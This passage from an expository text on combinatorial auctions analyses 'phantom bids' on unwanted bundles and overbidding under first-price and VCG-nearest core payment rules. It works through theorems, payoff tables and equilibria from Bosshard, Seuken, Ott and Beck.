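Without the phantom bid, bidder 1's best simple bid against the same rivals is 0.9 on $A$, which always wins alongside bidder 2. Bidder 1 then pays 0.7 when bidder 2 bids 1/2 and 0.9 when bidder 2 bids 1/10, for an average profit of 0.4, and both goods always go to someone who wants them. Adding the phantom bid and lowering the offer for $A$ raises bidder 1's average profit by 0.05, but it reduces the average total value, given that bidder 1 wants $A$, from 1.65 to 1.6.

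Whether a phantom bid helps or harms efficiency therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If bidder 1 would otherwise have lost to bidder 3, the phantom bid moves the goods from someone who values them at 1 to someone who values them at 1.2, even though bidder 1 has no use for $B$. If bidder 1 would otherwise have won together with bidder 2, it takes $B$ away from the one bidder who wanted it. The premium that bidder 1 offers for the pair over $A$ alone, 1/2 in this example, works like a reserve price on $B$ that the seller never set. While bidder 1 is in the auction, anyone who offers less than 1/2 for $B$ does not win it.

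Strategic offers on bundles can also misallocate goods when the bidder wants every good in them. Cantillon and Pesendorfer give an example with two bus routes, one local bidder for each, and a global bidder who can run both but saves nothing by running them together. Separate first-price auctions would give each route to the operator with the lowest cost. If the auction allows package bids, the global bidder offers the two routes together for less than the sum of its separate bids, so that an advantage on one route helps it win the other. The winner of each route then depends partly on the cost of the local bidder for the other route.

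## How general the incentive is and how large the gain can be

The incentive to make phantom bids extends beyond the three-bidder example, where one raised bidder 1's expected profit from 0.35 to 0.45. Bosshard and Seuken prove that in a wide class of auctions with three bidders and two goods, no equilibrium consists of simple bids alone, under either the first-price rule or the VCG-nearest rule. They also construct auctions in which a phantom bid multiplies a bidder's profit by an arbitrarily large factor. However, that construction takes the other bidders' bids as given, and the equilibrium theorems don't establish the size of the gain. Nobody has yet established how much phantom bids can earn when everyone adapts to them.

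### The auctions the theorems cover

As before, bidder 1 wants only $A$, bidder 2 wants only $B$, and bidder 3 wants the pair. Everyone knows that the pair is worth exactly 1 to bidder 3. The local bidders' values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are random and may be correlated. Bosshard and Seuken require four things of them:

- $\Pr[v_1>1]>0$. Bidder 1 sometimes values $A$ so highly that it would be willing to outbid bidder 3 alone.
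- $\Pr[v_2>0\mid v_1=x]>0$ for every $x>1$. When bidder 1 has such a high value, bidder 2 may be there to help.
- $\Pr[v_2<\varepsilon\mid v_1=x]>0$ for every $x>1$ and every $\varepsilon>0$. Bidder 2 may also be of almost no help.
- $\Pr[v_1+v_2<1]>0$. The goods are sometimes worth most to bidder 3.

They call this class LLG-A, after the two local bidders and the global one. A narrower class, LLG-B, adds the condition that $v_2$ is always below 1, so that bidder 2 never wants to outbid bidder 3 on its own. If the two local values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the auction belongs to LLG-A but not to LLG-B. If $v_2$ ranges only from 0 to 1, the auction belongs to both classes, as does the example with values of 6/5 and 4/5.

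These conditions are mild. They rule out local bidders whose values always coincide, since bidder 1 would then know that bidder 2's value was high whenever its own was. They also rule out the variant in which bidder 2 values $B$ at 4/5 or 1/10, because bidder 2 then always has something to contribute. Yet a phantom bid still raised bidder 1's profit by 0.05 in that variant, so the conditions are sufficient for the incentive but not all necessary. Bosshard and Seuken show that the first two are necessary in auctions of this shape under VCG-nearest. They fixed bidder 3's value only to simplify the analysis.

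### Why simple bids cannot be an equilibrium under first-price

In every equilibrium of an LLG-A auction under the first-price rule, some bidder places a phantom bid for at least some of its possible values (Bosshard and Seuken, Theorem 1). The proof is by contradiction. If there were an equilibrium in simple bids, bidder 1 would have a better bid when its value $v$ is above 1.

We start with the bids that bidder 1 faces. Bidder 3 always submits the same bid $g$ on the pair, because its value is fixed and strategies here are deterministic. This bid is at most 1. It is also above zero, because the local bidders' values sometimes total less than 1, and a bid just under 1 would then win at a profit. Three facts about bidder 2 follow.

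- It never bids more than $g$, since a bid of $g$ already wins $B$ for certain.
- It sometimes bids more than zero. If it never did, bidder 1 would bid $g$ on $A$ whenever $A$ was worth more than that, and any tiny bid on $B$ would win alongside.
- It sometimes bids next to nothing, because $B$ is sometimes worth next to nothing to it.

Bidder 1's threshold for the pair is therefore always $g$. Its threshold for $A$ alone is $g$ minus bidder 2's bid, so that threshold is sometimes well below $g$ and sometimes almost equal to it.

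Now let $a$ be bidder 1's simple bid on $A$. If $a<g$, bidder 1 loses with some probability $q>0$, namely when bidder 2 bids less than $g-a$. It can submit

$$(A,a+\varepsilon)\oplus(AB,g+\varepsilon)$$

instead. Whenever bidder 2 bids at least $g-a$, the two separate offers total at least $g+\varepsilon$, and bidder 1 wins $A$ as before for $\varepsilon$ more. Otherwise it wins the pair, where it used to win nothing. Its expected profit changes by $q(v-g)-\varepsilon$, which is positive for small $\varepsilon$ because $v>1\ge g$.

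If $a\ge g$, bidder 1 always wins, so it may as well bid exactly $g$. It can instead submit $(A,a')\oplus(AB,g)$, where $a'<g$ is an amount that would win at least occasionally. When bidder 2 bids at least $g-a'$, bidder 1 gets $A$ for $a'$ and saves $g-a'$. Otherwise it wins the pair for $g$ and earns the same as before. Adding an offer for the pair therefore improves on any simple bid by bidder 1, which rules out the supposed equilibrium.

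The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium with phantom bids exists. Theorists have proved that equilibria exist for only some kinds of combinatorial auction, and a first-price LLG-A auction might have no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

### Why the VCG-nearest rule does not help

The VCG-nearest rule was meant to leave bidders with less to gain from strategy than first-price does. When two local bidders have bid $b_1$ and $b_2$ on their own goods and win against a bid of $g$ on the pair, bidder 1's Vickrey price is $t_1=g-\min(b_2,g)$. As in the earlier example with bids of 7, 6 and 10, it pays the average of that price and its own bid, with the bid counted only up to $g$:

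$$p_1=\tfrac12\big(t_1+\min(b_1,g)\big).$$

This halfway formula is enough to make shading profitable. Suppose bidder 1's value is below $g$ and it bids that value. If it lowers its bid slightly, it saves half of the reduction every time it still wins. It loses only the auctions it would have barely won, where it would have paid its full value and earned nothing.

Theorem 2 extends the result to LLG-B auctions under this rule, provided that bidder 3 bids truthfully, which is its best choice whatever the others do, so $g=1$. The theorem also requires $v_2<1$ because bidders may bid above value under VCG-nearest, which they don't do under first-price. If bidder 2 valued $B$ at more than 1, it could bid 5 without paying more, because its payment stops rising once its bid reaches $g$. Bidder 1's offer for the pair could then lose to bidder 2. When $v_2<1$, overbidding raises bidder 2's payment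 in a simple-bid equilibrium, so its bid stays below 1.

The rest of the proof follows the same two cases. Bidder 1 again adds an offer for the pair and raises both offers by $\varepsilon$ if its simple bid is below 1. Bidder 2's Vickrey price depends on the difference between the two offers, which stays the same, so the halfway formula still holds.

If bidder 1's simple bid is 1 or more, it always wins and pays $\tfrac12(T+1)$, where $T$ is its threshold for $A$. Switching to $(A,a')\oplus(AB,1)$ can now lower or raise its payment. When $T\le a'$, bidder 1 pays $\tfrac12(T+a')$, saving $\tfrac12(1-a')$. When $T$ lies between $a'$ and 1, it wins the pair and pays 1, which is $\tfrac12(1-T)$ more than before. This loss is always smaller than the saving, so the switch is profitable if the saving is at least as likely as the loss. Bidder 1 can ensure this by choosing $a'$ close enough to 1 that,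 given $T<1$, $T$ is more likely than not to be at most $a'$.

### Against rivals who tell the truth

Phantom bids can be useful even when a bidder's rivals bid truthfully. By Proposition 1 of Bosshard and Seuken, in an LLG-B auction under either payment rule, a bidder 1 with a value above 1 has no simple best reply when both rivals bid their true values.

We can calculate the size of the effect by hand in one case. Suppose $v_2$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and both rivals bid truthfully. The threshold $T=1-v_2$ is then also uniform between 0 and 1, so a simple bid of $a$ wins with probability $a$.

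Under first-price, the simple bid earns $a(v-a)$, which is largest at $a=v/2$. The bid $(A,a)\oplus(AB,1)$ earns

$$a(v-a)+(1-a)(v-1)=v-1+a(1-a),$$

which is largest at $a=\tfrac12$. Under VCG-nearest, the simple bid earns $av-\tfrac34a^2$, and bidder 1 does best with $a=2v/3$, or with $a=1$ if $v$ is 3/2 or more. The phantom bid earns $v-1+a-\tfrac34a^2$, and the best $a$ is 2/3.

| Bidder 1's value for $A$ | First-price: simple | First-price: phantom | VCG-nearest: simple | VCG-nearest: phantom | Highest possible profit |
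|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.533 | 0.700 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.500 |

The phantom bid raises profit by 25 to 33 percent under first-price and by 7 to 11 percent under VCG-nearest, where a simple bidder already keeps half of the difference between its bid and its threshold. Under either rule, profit stays below the maximum, which is what a truthful bidder would earn under Vickrey pricing. This is because there are now infinitely many possible thresholds, and with two goods bidder 1 has only two useful offers. More goods would give it more offers.

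### One offer for every state of the world

Bosshard and Seuken use this idea in Theorem 3 to show how far the gain can go. A version with four goods contains the whole mechanism. The goods are a prize $P$, two signalling goods $X$ and $Y$, and a good $H$. Bidder 1 values the prize at 1 and has no use for anything else. A competitor always bids a large amount $C$ on all four goods. A helper wants $H$ and some random selection of the signalling goods, and it bids slightly less than $C$ for them. (Bosshard and Seuken leave out $H$, so in one state their helper bids on an empty bundle. The additional good repairs this and changes nothing else.)

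Bidder 1 and the helper can win only together, by matching $C$, so bidder 1's threshold for the prize is the gap between $C$ and the helper's bid. In state $j$ this gap is $1-1/2^j$, and the probability of state $j$ is proportional to $2^j$.

| State | Helper bids on | Probability | Gap that bidder 1 must fill | Bidder 1's winning offer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $HXY$ | 1/15 | 1/2 | 1/2 for $P$ | 1/2 |
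| 2 | $HX$ | 2/15 | 3/4 | 3/4 for $PY$ | 1/4 |
| 3 | $HY$ | 4/15 | 7/8 | 7/8 for $PX$ | 1/8 |
| 4 | $H$ | 8/15 | 15/16 | 15/16 for $PXY$ | 1/16 |

Bidder 1 submits all four offers as one XOR bid. In each state, the winning offer is for the prize and exactly those signalling goods that the helper leaves free. Suppose the helper bids on $HX$. The offers for $PX$ and $PXY$ conflict with the helper's bid because they also include $X$, and bidder 1 cannot match $C$ without the helper. The offers for $P$ and $PY$ are both compatible with the helper's bid, and the auctioneer takes the higher one, which is 3/4 for $PY$. This offer and the helper's bid add up to exactly $C$, and they win because the tie rule favors the allocation with more winners. The other states work the same way.

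This depends on how the construction assigns prices to bundles. When the helper leaves more goods free, more of bidder 1's offers fit, and the auctioneer always picks the highest one that fits. The offer meant for a given state must therefore be the highest that fits in that state. Bosshard and Seuken ensure this by pairing smaller helper bundles with larger gaps.

The probabilities are chosen so that every simple bid earns little on average. A bid of 1/2 on $P$ alone earns a lot when it wins, but it wins only in state 1, so it averages 1/30. A bid of 15/16 always wins and earns 1/16, the most a simple bid can earn. The four phantom and simple offers together average 4/30, with 1/30 coming from each state, because each offer wins at the lowest possible price.

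With $L$ price levels in place of four, the best simple bid earns $1/2^L$ and the full list of offers earns $L/(2^{L+1}-2)$. The ratio is

$$\frac{L}{2-2^{1-L}}.$$

| Signalling goods | Price levels | Ratio of best phantom to best simple profit | Best simple profit on a prize worth \$1 million | Best phantom profit on the same prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | \$250,000 | \$333,333 |
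| 2 | 4 | 2.13 | \$62,500 | \$133,333 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.02 | \$3,906 | \$15,686 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.00 | \$15 | \$122 |

Each signalling good doubles the number of bundles the helper can bid on, so $m$ of them allow $2^m$ price levels and multiply bidder 1's profit by about $2^{m-1}$. With ten signalling goods, bidder 1 multiplies its profit by about 512, and it must make 1,024 separate offers although it wants only one good.

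Theorem 4 gives the same growth under VCG-nearest, using a construction that makes the rule behave like first-price for bidder 1. Two further bidders each bid $C$ on a good of their own, and a third bids $C$ on those two goods plus the prize. The rival for the prize bids $C$ on its own bundle of signalling goods and $C+1-1/2^j$ on that bundle plus the prize, so bidder 1's threshold is again $1-1/2^j$. The two added winners have Vickrey prices of zero, but they and bidder 1 must together pay $C$ to satisfy the bidder they displaced. Splitting the difference between $C$ and their Vickrey prices three ways would charge bidder 1 far more than it bid. No winner can be charged more than its bid, so the rule charges bidder 1 its entire bid and collects the rest from the other two. VCG-nearest keeps the winners' total payment as low as the core allows, but a particular winner may still pay its full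 bid.

### What the large multiples amount to

The table also shows a weakness of these figures, since both profits fall sharply as the ratio rises. The gain from phantom bids is 8.3 percent of the prize's value with two price levels, 7.1 percent with four and 1.2 percent with eight. With sixteen levels, bidder 1 submits sixteen offers to earn an additional \$107 on a prize worth \$1 million.

This is no accident of the construction. Let $r$ be the best profit that a bidder with value $v$ can make with a simple bid on $A$ under first-price, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that its threshold is at most $x$. Since no simple bid earns more than $r$, we have $(v-x)F(x)\le r$ for every $x$, and so $F(x)\le r/(v-x)$. No bid of any kind can earn more than the area under $F$ up to $v$, and this area is at most

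$$r\left(1+\ln\frac{v}{r}\right).$$

The improvement from phantom bids is therefore at most $r\ln(v/r)$, which never exceeds $v/e$, or about 37 percent of the value of the good. Phantom bids can multiply a profit many times over only when the bidder would otherwise earn very little, and a tenfold increase is possible only if the best simple bid earns less than about one eight-thousandth of $v$. The same limits hold under VCG-nearest, because a simple bidder there pays no more than its bid. The first row of the table, where phantom bids add a third to a profit that was worth having, is a better guide to what a bidder might care about.

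A more serious reservation is that Theorem 3 has the helper and the competitor follow fixed strategies that make little sense for them under the first-price rule. The helper bids almost $C$ and pays its full bid. If its value equals its bid, it earns nothing and would do better to bid less, leaving bidder 1 a larger gap to fill. That would move the thresholds and upset the balance that made every simple bid so poor. Bosshard and Seuken acknowledge that a much tighter limit, perhaps a constant factor, might hold in equilibrium, but they have not done the analysis needed to find one. They do not expect the extreme construction to appear unchanged in a real auction, and limits on the number of offers per bidder would weaken it anyway.

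Even so, the construction gives some reason to doubt designers' advice that bidding on the packages of interest, at or near their true values, is a safe approximation to the best strategy. One can choose the rivals' values so that their scripted bids are truthful. Under VCG-nearest, Theorem 4 then describes a bidder who faces honest competitors and still misses most of its possible profit if it bids only on what it wants.

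### Equilibria computed without phantom bids

If simple bids are often not an equilibrium, much of the literature on these auctions has studied something slightly different from the auction itself. Beyond the smallest cases, researchers find equilibria by computer, and they usually fix in advance which bundles each bidder may bid on to keep the search manageable. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) warn that such shortcuts can create false precision. For example, a program that forces everyone to bid zero will report a perfect equilibrium, because it allows no deviation that would help. They designed their method to check each result against every bid the auction allows, including those the search skipped.

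Their own three-bidder tests nevertheless allow each local bidder only one offer, on the good it wants. They state this restriction and name two exceptions in the literature, the later work of Bosshard and Seuken and that of Ott and Beck. Ott and Beck let bidders in the three-bidder auction bid on every bundle under one special payment rule. Bosshard and Seuken observe that the overbids in the only equilibrium of that auction are also phantom bids, though no seller uses the rule.

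How much the restriction matters is easy to check in the best-known test case. Each local value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the global value anywhere between 0 and 2, and the seller uses VCG-nearest. Ausubel and Baranov, and independently Goeree and Lien, worked out the equilibrium in simple bids. Each local bidder bids $3-2\sqrt2$, or about 0.17, below its value, and bids nothing if its value is lower than that. A local bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.83 and earns 0.343 on average. Against the same rivals, the bid

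$$(A,0.8)\oplus(AB,1)$$

earns 0.365, about 6 percent more, without ever offering more than the bundle is worth. The textbook equilibrium therefore stops being one as soon as local bidders may bid on both goods. Bosshard and colleagues include this case among their tests and compute its equilibrium until no bidder can gain more than 0.00001 by changing the amount it bids on its own good. The gain from the offer for the pair is some two thousand times larger.

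Most of that gain comes from bidder 1 paying less when the two local bidders share the goods, not from winning the pair. In those cases the offer of 1 means bidder 2 must pay at least 0.2, which lowers bidder 1's payment by up to 0.1. The next section covers this separate use of phantom bids.

In *Beyond Truthful Reporting*, Pekeč and Xu derive a similar bid by looking for the one that guarantees a bidder the most in the worst case. In their example there are two identical items, and bidder 1 would pay 10 for one and nothing for a second. A local rival's bid for one item and a global rival's bid for both are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 7 and 13. The bid that does best in the worst case, 6 for one item and 13 for both, also earns the most on average, 8.0 against 4.9 for truthful bidding. Ordinary shading accounts for most of the difference, since a single offer of about 3.5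 for one item earns about 7.2. Adding the offer for both raises earnings by another 11 percent. That offer never wins as long as the local rival bids at least 7, but if that rival stays away, bidder 1 could pay as much as 13 for two items worth 10 to it.

Later computational work has mostly kept the restriction to bundles of interest.

- *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) trains neural networks to bid in an auction with four local and two global bidders, and gives each of them two bundles to bid on, both of which it wants.
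- Bosshard, Wang and Seuken (2022), in *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, also allow each bidder in an auction of this kind its two bundles of interest.
- *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) compares three core-selecting rules in the three-bidder auction at several degrees of correlation, with one permitted bundle per bidder.

The rankings of payment rules in such studies may well stay the same if bidders can make phantom bids, but nobody can tell from the computations. Excluding phantom bids could favor one rule over another if phantom bids work better under some rules than others.

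A few studies have relaxed these limits. A University of Zurich bachelor thesis (2015) built on the results of Ott and Beck, using computational methods to find new equilibria with overbids under several payment rules. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) trained software agents to bid in simulated auctions with several rounds. They caution against simplifying the problem by letting agents bid only on packages they value, citing Bosshard and Seuken's theorems as a well-known reason. Yet they suggest this restriction for small local bidders, if a model has to include them, to save computing time. The theorems are about sealed bids rather than auctions with many rounds, but they show that bidding only on valued packages can be suboptimal for just such a bidder, one who wants a single licence.

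## A losing phantom bid that makes another winner pay more

In the textbook case at the end of the last section, bidder 1's offer for the pair helped it mainly in auctions where that offer lost. A rule that picks payments from the minimum-revenue core makes this possible. The winners must together pay enough to satisfy the losing bidders, and whatever one winner does not pay, another must. The core conditions also count every offer, including a winner's offers for bundles it did not get. A winner can therefore use a losing offer to raise the minimum another winner must pay, and so reduce its own share.

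This tactic works only under some payment rules. Under first-price rules, a losing bid doesn't change anyone's payment. Under Vickrey pricing, it can raise another winner's price, but the bidder who makes it doesn't pay less as a result.

### A higher bid and a lower price

Bosshard, Wang and Seuken, in *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with three bidders and two goods under the VCG-nearest rule. Bidder 2 raises its offer for the pair from 5 to 7, and no other bid changes.

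| Bidder | Offer for $A$ | Offer for $B$ | Offer for the pair | Payment when bidder 2 offers 5 for the pair | Payment when bidder 2 offers 7 for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (wins) | none | none | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | none | 4 (wins) | 5 or 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Bidders 1 and 2 win one good each in both cases, since their offers total 8. Bidder 3 offers 6 for the pair, so bidders 1 and 2 must pay at least 6 between them.

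With the offer of 5, the other two bidders would pay at most 6 for everything if bidder 1 were absent. Bidder 2 offers 4 for the good it actually gets, so bidder 1's Vickrey price is $6-4=2$. The same calculation gives bidder 2 a Vickrey price of 2. Together the two prices fall 2 short of 6, and the rule splits the shortfall equally, so each winner pays 3.

With the offer of 7, bidder 2 would take both goods if bidder 1 were absent, so bidder 1's Vickrey price rises to $7-4=3$. Bidder 2's own Vickrey price depends only on the other bidders' offers and stays at 2. The shortfall is now 1, so bidder 1 pays 3.5 and bidder 2 pays 2.5. The seller collects 6 either way. (A payment rule under which a higher bid never lowers the bidder's price is called non-decreasing, and VCG-nearest is not one.)

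The example lists only bids, so bidder 2 might want both goods. Suppose instead that it values $B$ at 4 and has no use for $A$. Its honest bid is then 4 on $B$, which also counts as 4 on the pair. Bidder 1's Vickrey price is still 2, because bidder 3's offer of 6 determines it, and each winner still pays 3. If bidder 2 adds an offer of 7 for the pair, it pays 2.5, as in the table. That offer is a phantom bid, and it exceeds bidder 2's value for the pair by 3.

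Let $c$ be bidder 2's offer for the pair. For $c$ between 6 and 8, bidder 1's Vickrey price is $c-4$, and bidder 2 pays

$$6-\frac{c}{2}.$$

Each extra unit on the losing offer saves bidder 2 half a unit, until at $c=8$ it pays 2, its Vickrey price, and can save no more. But 8 is also the total of the two separate offers, so the most profitable losing bid is also the closest to winning, and with anything higher bidder 2 wins both goods.

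### When the losing bid wins

Suppose bidder 1 had offered 2.5 for $A$ instead of 4. Without the phantom bid, the two local bidders would still win, with a total of 6.5 against bidder 3's 6. Their Vickrey prices would be 2 and 3.5, so bidder 2 would pay 3.75 and earn 0.25. With its phantom bid of 7 for the pair, bidder 2 wins both goods and pays 6, the most the others would have paid for them. The pair is worth only 4 to it, so it loses 2.

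So the phantom bid gains 0.5 if bidder 1 offers 4 and loses 2.25 if bidder 1 offers 2.5. If those are the only two possibilities, the bid is profitable on average only when the chance of the low offer is below 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

Bidder 2 can get the same saving more safely by lowering its offer for $B$ from 4 to 3. Bidder 1's Vickrey price then rises to $6-3=3$, and bidder 2 again pays 2.5. If bidder 1 turns out to offer less than 3, bidder 2 loses the auction and earns nothing, whereas the phantom bid would have given it a loss of 2. Against this particular rival for the pair, this ordinary shading is at least as good as the phantom bid in every case.

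The phantom bid becomes more attractive when bidder 2 does not know what bidder 3 will offer. The next table keeps bidder 1's offer at 4 and bidder 3's offers for single goods at 2, and varies only bidder 3's offer for the pair. It shows bidder 2's profit when bidder 2 values $B$ at 4 and has no use for $A$.

| Bidder 3's offer for the pair | Bidder 2 offers 4 for $B$ | Bidder 2 offers 3 for $B$ | Bidder 2 offers 4 for $B$ and 7 for the pair |
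|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A shaded bid shifts some of the payment to bidder 1, but it also lowers the two local bidders' joint bid, so they lose to an offer of 7.5. The phantom bid makes bidder 1 pay at least 3 without lowering bidder 2's offer for $B$. It does at least as well as the other two bids in every row, and better than both in the first. The only risk is that bidder 1 offers less than 3, which would let the phantom bid win.

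The danger shrinks when the wanted good is very valuable. In the textbook case, $A$ was worth 1 to bidder 1, so bidder 1 could pay up to 1 for the pair without a loss. Bidding 0.8 for $A$ and 1 for the pair earns bidder 1 an average of 0.022 more than bidding 0.8 for $A$ alone. The whole improvement comes from shifting payments to bidder 2 in auctions where both local bidders win, which is worth about 0.025 on average. In auctions where the bid for the pair displaces bidder 2 or wins where bidder 1 would have lost, gains and losses nearly cancel, for a net loss of about 0.003.

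Bosshard, Wang and Seuken see a further use for such bids in the combinatorial clock auction. Its activity rules require a bidder's demand to fall consistently as prices rise, which limits how bidders can misstate their interests. A bidder might still be able to lower its expected payment by exaggerating its demand for a larger package while satisfying these rules. They suggest investigating this possibility but do not work out a full strategy.

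### Overbids when everyone knows everyone's values

The other local bidder can shift costs in the same way. Under full information, Ott and Beck found equilibria with overbids in every auction that charges minimum-revenue core payments, whatever the goods and values. These equilibria can bring the seller strictly more revenue than the familiar equilibria with shaded bids, and can divide the cost less evenly among the winners.

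In the example with values of 7 for $A$, 6 for $B$ and 10 for the pair, suppose every bidder offers its true value for what it wants, and each local bidder also makes an offer for the pair, $c_1$ from bidder 1 and $c_2$ from bidder 2. If both pair offers are between 10 and 13, they lose (with ties at 13 going to the separate offers for $A$ and $B$). The Vickrey prices are then $c_2-6$ for bidder 1 and $c_1-7$ for bidder 2, so each bidder's phantom bid sets the other's price.

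| Bidder 1 offers for the pair | Bidder 2 offers for the pair | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

All three rows are equilibria under any minimum-revenue core rule. *Nash Equilibria of Sealed-Bid Combinatorial Auctions* (Beck and Ott, 2014), a later paper by the same two economists, gives a test for checking them. A bid is a best reply exactly when the bidder wins something it would also have won with a truthful bid against the same rivals, and pays only the Vickrey price for it. In each row the two Vickrey prices add up to at least 10, so the rule has no shortfall to divide and both local bidders pay exactly those prices.

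The first row gives the same payments as honest bidding under VCG-nearest, but honest bids are not an equilibrium because bidder 1 would lower its offer for $A$ to 4. In the first row, bidder 2's phantom bid of 11.5 means that bidder 1 must offer at least 5.5 to win $A$, so it gains nothing by offering less. In the second row, the local bidders pay 11, although bidder 3's bid required them to pay only 10. Neither local bidder gains by lowering its own phantom bid, because that would reduce only the other's price.

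These results show that such equilibria exist, which is weak evidence that bidders will play them. Beck and Ott prove that under full information almost any outcome of these auctions is an equilibrium outcome, as long as no valuable good goes unsold and nobody pays more than their winnings are worth. For instance, if bidder 3 bids 20 for the pair and the local bidders bid nothing, bidder 3 wins both goods for free. Neither local bidder would profit from bidding the 20 needed to win, so this is an equilibrium, even though the goods are worth 13 to the local bidders and only 10 to bidder 3. Beck and Ott caution against drawing conclusions from any particular equilibrium.

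Discarding dominated strategies shortens the list. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against all possible rival bids and better against at least one. Bidder 3's offer of 20 is dominated by its honest offer of 10, because offering 20 could make it pay more than 10 when rivals bid high. Ott and Beck use this restriction for their results on bidders who are uncertain about one another's values.

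### The threshold problem

Uncertainty creates the threshold problem. Two local bidders can beat a global bidder only if their combined bids exceed the global bidder's, but each would prefer the other to pay most of the total. If both hold back, they may lose an auction they should have won.

Suppose the local bidders know that their values are 7 and 6, but know only that bidder 3's value for the pair is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. Bidder 3 bids its value, and the rule is VCG-nearest. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the local bidders' offers for their own goods. If bidder 1 raises its offer slightly, it wins slightly more often, gaining $7-b_1$ each extra time, but it pays half of the increase whenever bidder 3's offer lies between $b_1$ and $b_1+b_2$. These effects balance when $7-b_1=b_2/2$. Likewise, bidder 2's effects balance when $6-b_2=b_1/2$, so the equilibrium in simple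 bids is $b_1=16/3$ and $b_2=10/3$.

The local bidders' offers therefore total about 8.67, although their goods are worth 13 to them. Whenever bidder 3's value falls between 8.67 and 13, bidder 3 wins the goods even though the local bidders value them more.

Ott and Beck describe a setting with incomplete information in which overbids remove this problem. In that setting, at least one bidder overbids in every equilibrium in undominated strategies under every minimum-revenue core rule, and no bidder bids below its value for the bundle it wins. The resulting allocation maximizes total value, and the payments are in the core for the bidders' true values.

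The example above has an equilibrium with the same features. Let bidder 1 offer 7 for $A$, and let bidder 2 submit

$$(B,6)\oplus(AB,13).$$

The separate offers also total 13, and the tie goes to the two local bidders, so they win whenever bidder 3 offers less than 13. Because of bidder 2's offer for the pair, bidder 1 must pay at least $13-6=7$, whatever bidder 3 does. Bidder 2 then pays only the amount by which bidder 3's offer exceeds 7, or nothing if it is 7 or less. Bidder 1 cannot get $A$ for less than 7, and bidder 2 always pays its Vickrey price, so neither can do better by bidding differently.

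| Average over bidder 3's possible values | Simple bids | With bidder 2's phantom bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's profit | 1.88 | 0 |
| Bidder 2's profit | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Bidder 3's profit | 3.21 | 1.23 |
| Seller's revenue | 6.79 | 10.00 |
| Total value of the result | 13.76 | 14.23 |

The phantom bid makes the auction fully efficient, which adds 0.47 to the total value, but it shifts much larger amounts between the participants. Bidder 1 loses its entire profit of 1.88, even though it wins $A$ more often than before. Bidder 3 loses almost 2, because it now has to beat 13 and pays 13 when it does. The seller gains 3.21 and bidder 2 gains 1.12. A designer who cared only about efficiency would welcome the phantom bid, but bidder 1 might reasonably object to paying its full value while the other local bidder often gets $B$ for nothing.

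Bidder 1 also has no reason to take part, since it earns nothing either way. If it stays away, or offers even slightly less than 7, bidder 2's offer for the pair beats every offer from bidder 3 below 13. Bidder 2 then pays bidder 3's offer for a pair that is worth 6 to bidder 2, and it loses about 0.33 on average if bidder 1 stays away entirely. The equilibrium therefore requires bidder 2 to know bidder 1's value exactly and bidder 1 to keep offering the full 7. If bidder 2 were unsure of bidder 1's value, it would have to lower its offer for the pair, and some of the threshold problem would return.

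### How far the results reach

Ott and Beck also study a more standard setting, in which bidders' values are private and independent. For a particular set of minimum-revenue core rules, they find equilibria that combine shading with overbids. These equilibria are more efficient on average than those found when bidders may not overbid, and bring in more revenue than Vickrey pricing.

Bosshard and Seuken object that the auction Ott and Beck constructed uses an artificial "favored-bidder" payment rule. They also say that Ott and Beck have no result for a rule in actual use when bidders are uncertain about each other's values, and do not examine how far their examples generalise. The objection is fair for the setting with independent values. It seems weaker for the setting in which some bidder always overbids, because Ott and Beck state that result for every minimum-revenue core rule, including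 VCG-nearest. How common such settings are remains an open question.

Neither result distinguishes phantom bids from other overbids. A bidder who wants both goods can shift costs just as well by overstating their value for the pair, because the core conditions depend only on the amounts offered.

*Overbidding Strategies in Combinatorial Auctions* (Perschak, 2015), a Zurich bachelor thesis that extended Ott and Beck's results by computer, suggested that overbidding could explain some peculiar results of real auctions. Genuine demand for the larger bundle could also explain them. Experimenters can tell the two apart because they assign bidders' values themselves. *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, 2018) found that laboratory bidders do respond to the incentive to overbid, though less strongly than theory predicts.

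## Feigned demand in ascending auctions

In the auctions discussed so far, every bidder submits all its offers before seeing anyone else's. Many combinatorial auctions run in rounds instead. The auctioneer announces a price for each good, and the bidders name the bundles they would buy at those prices. The auctioneer then raises the prices of the goods that several bidders are competing for and asks again, until the competition stops. In an early round, a bidder can therefore bid on a good it does not want, see how the prices change, and drop the good before it has to buy it. The risk of having to buy the good depends on the rules, which differ considerably between two auctions that are both called the "combinatorial clock auction".

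### Two designs with one name

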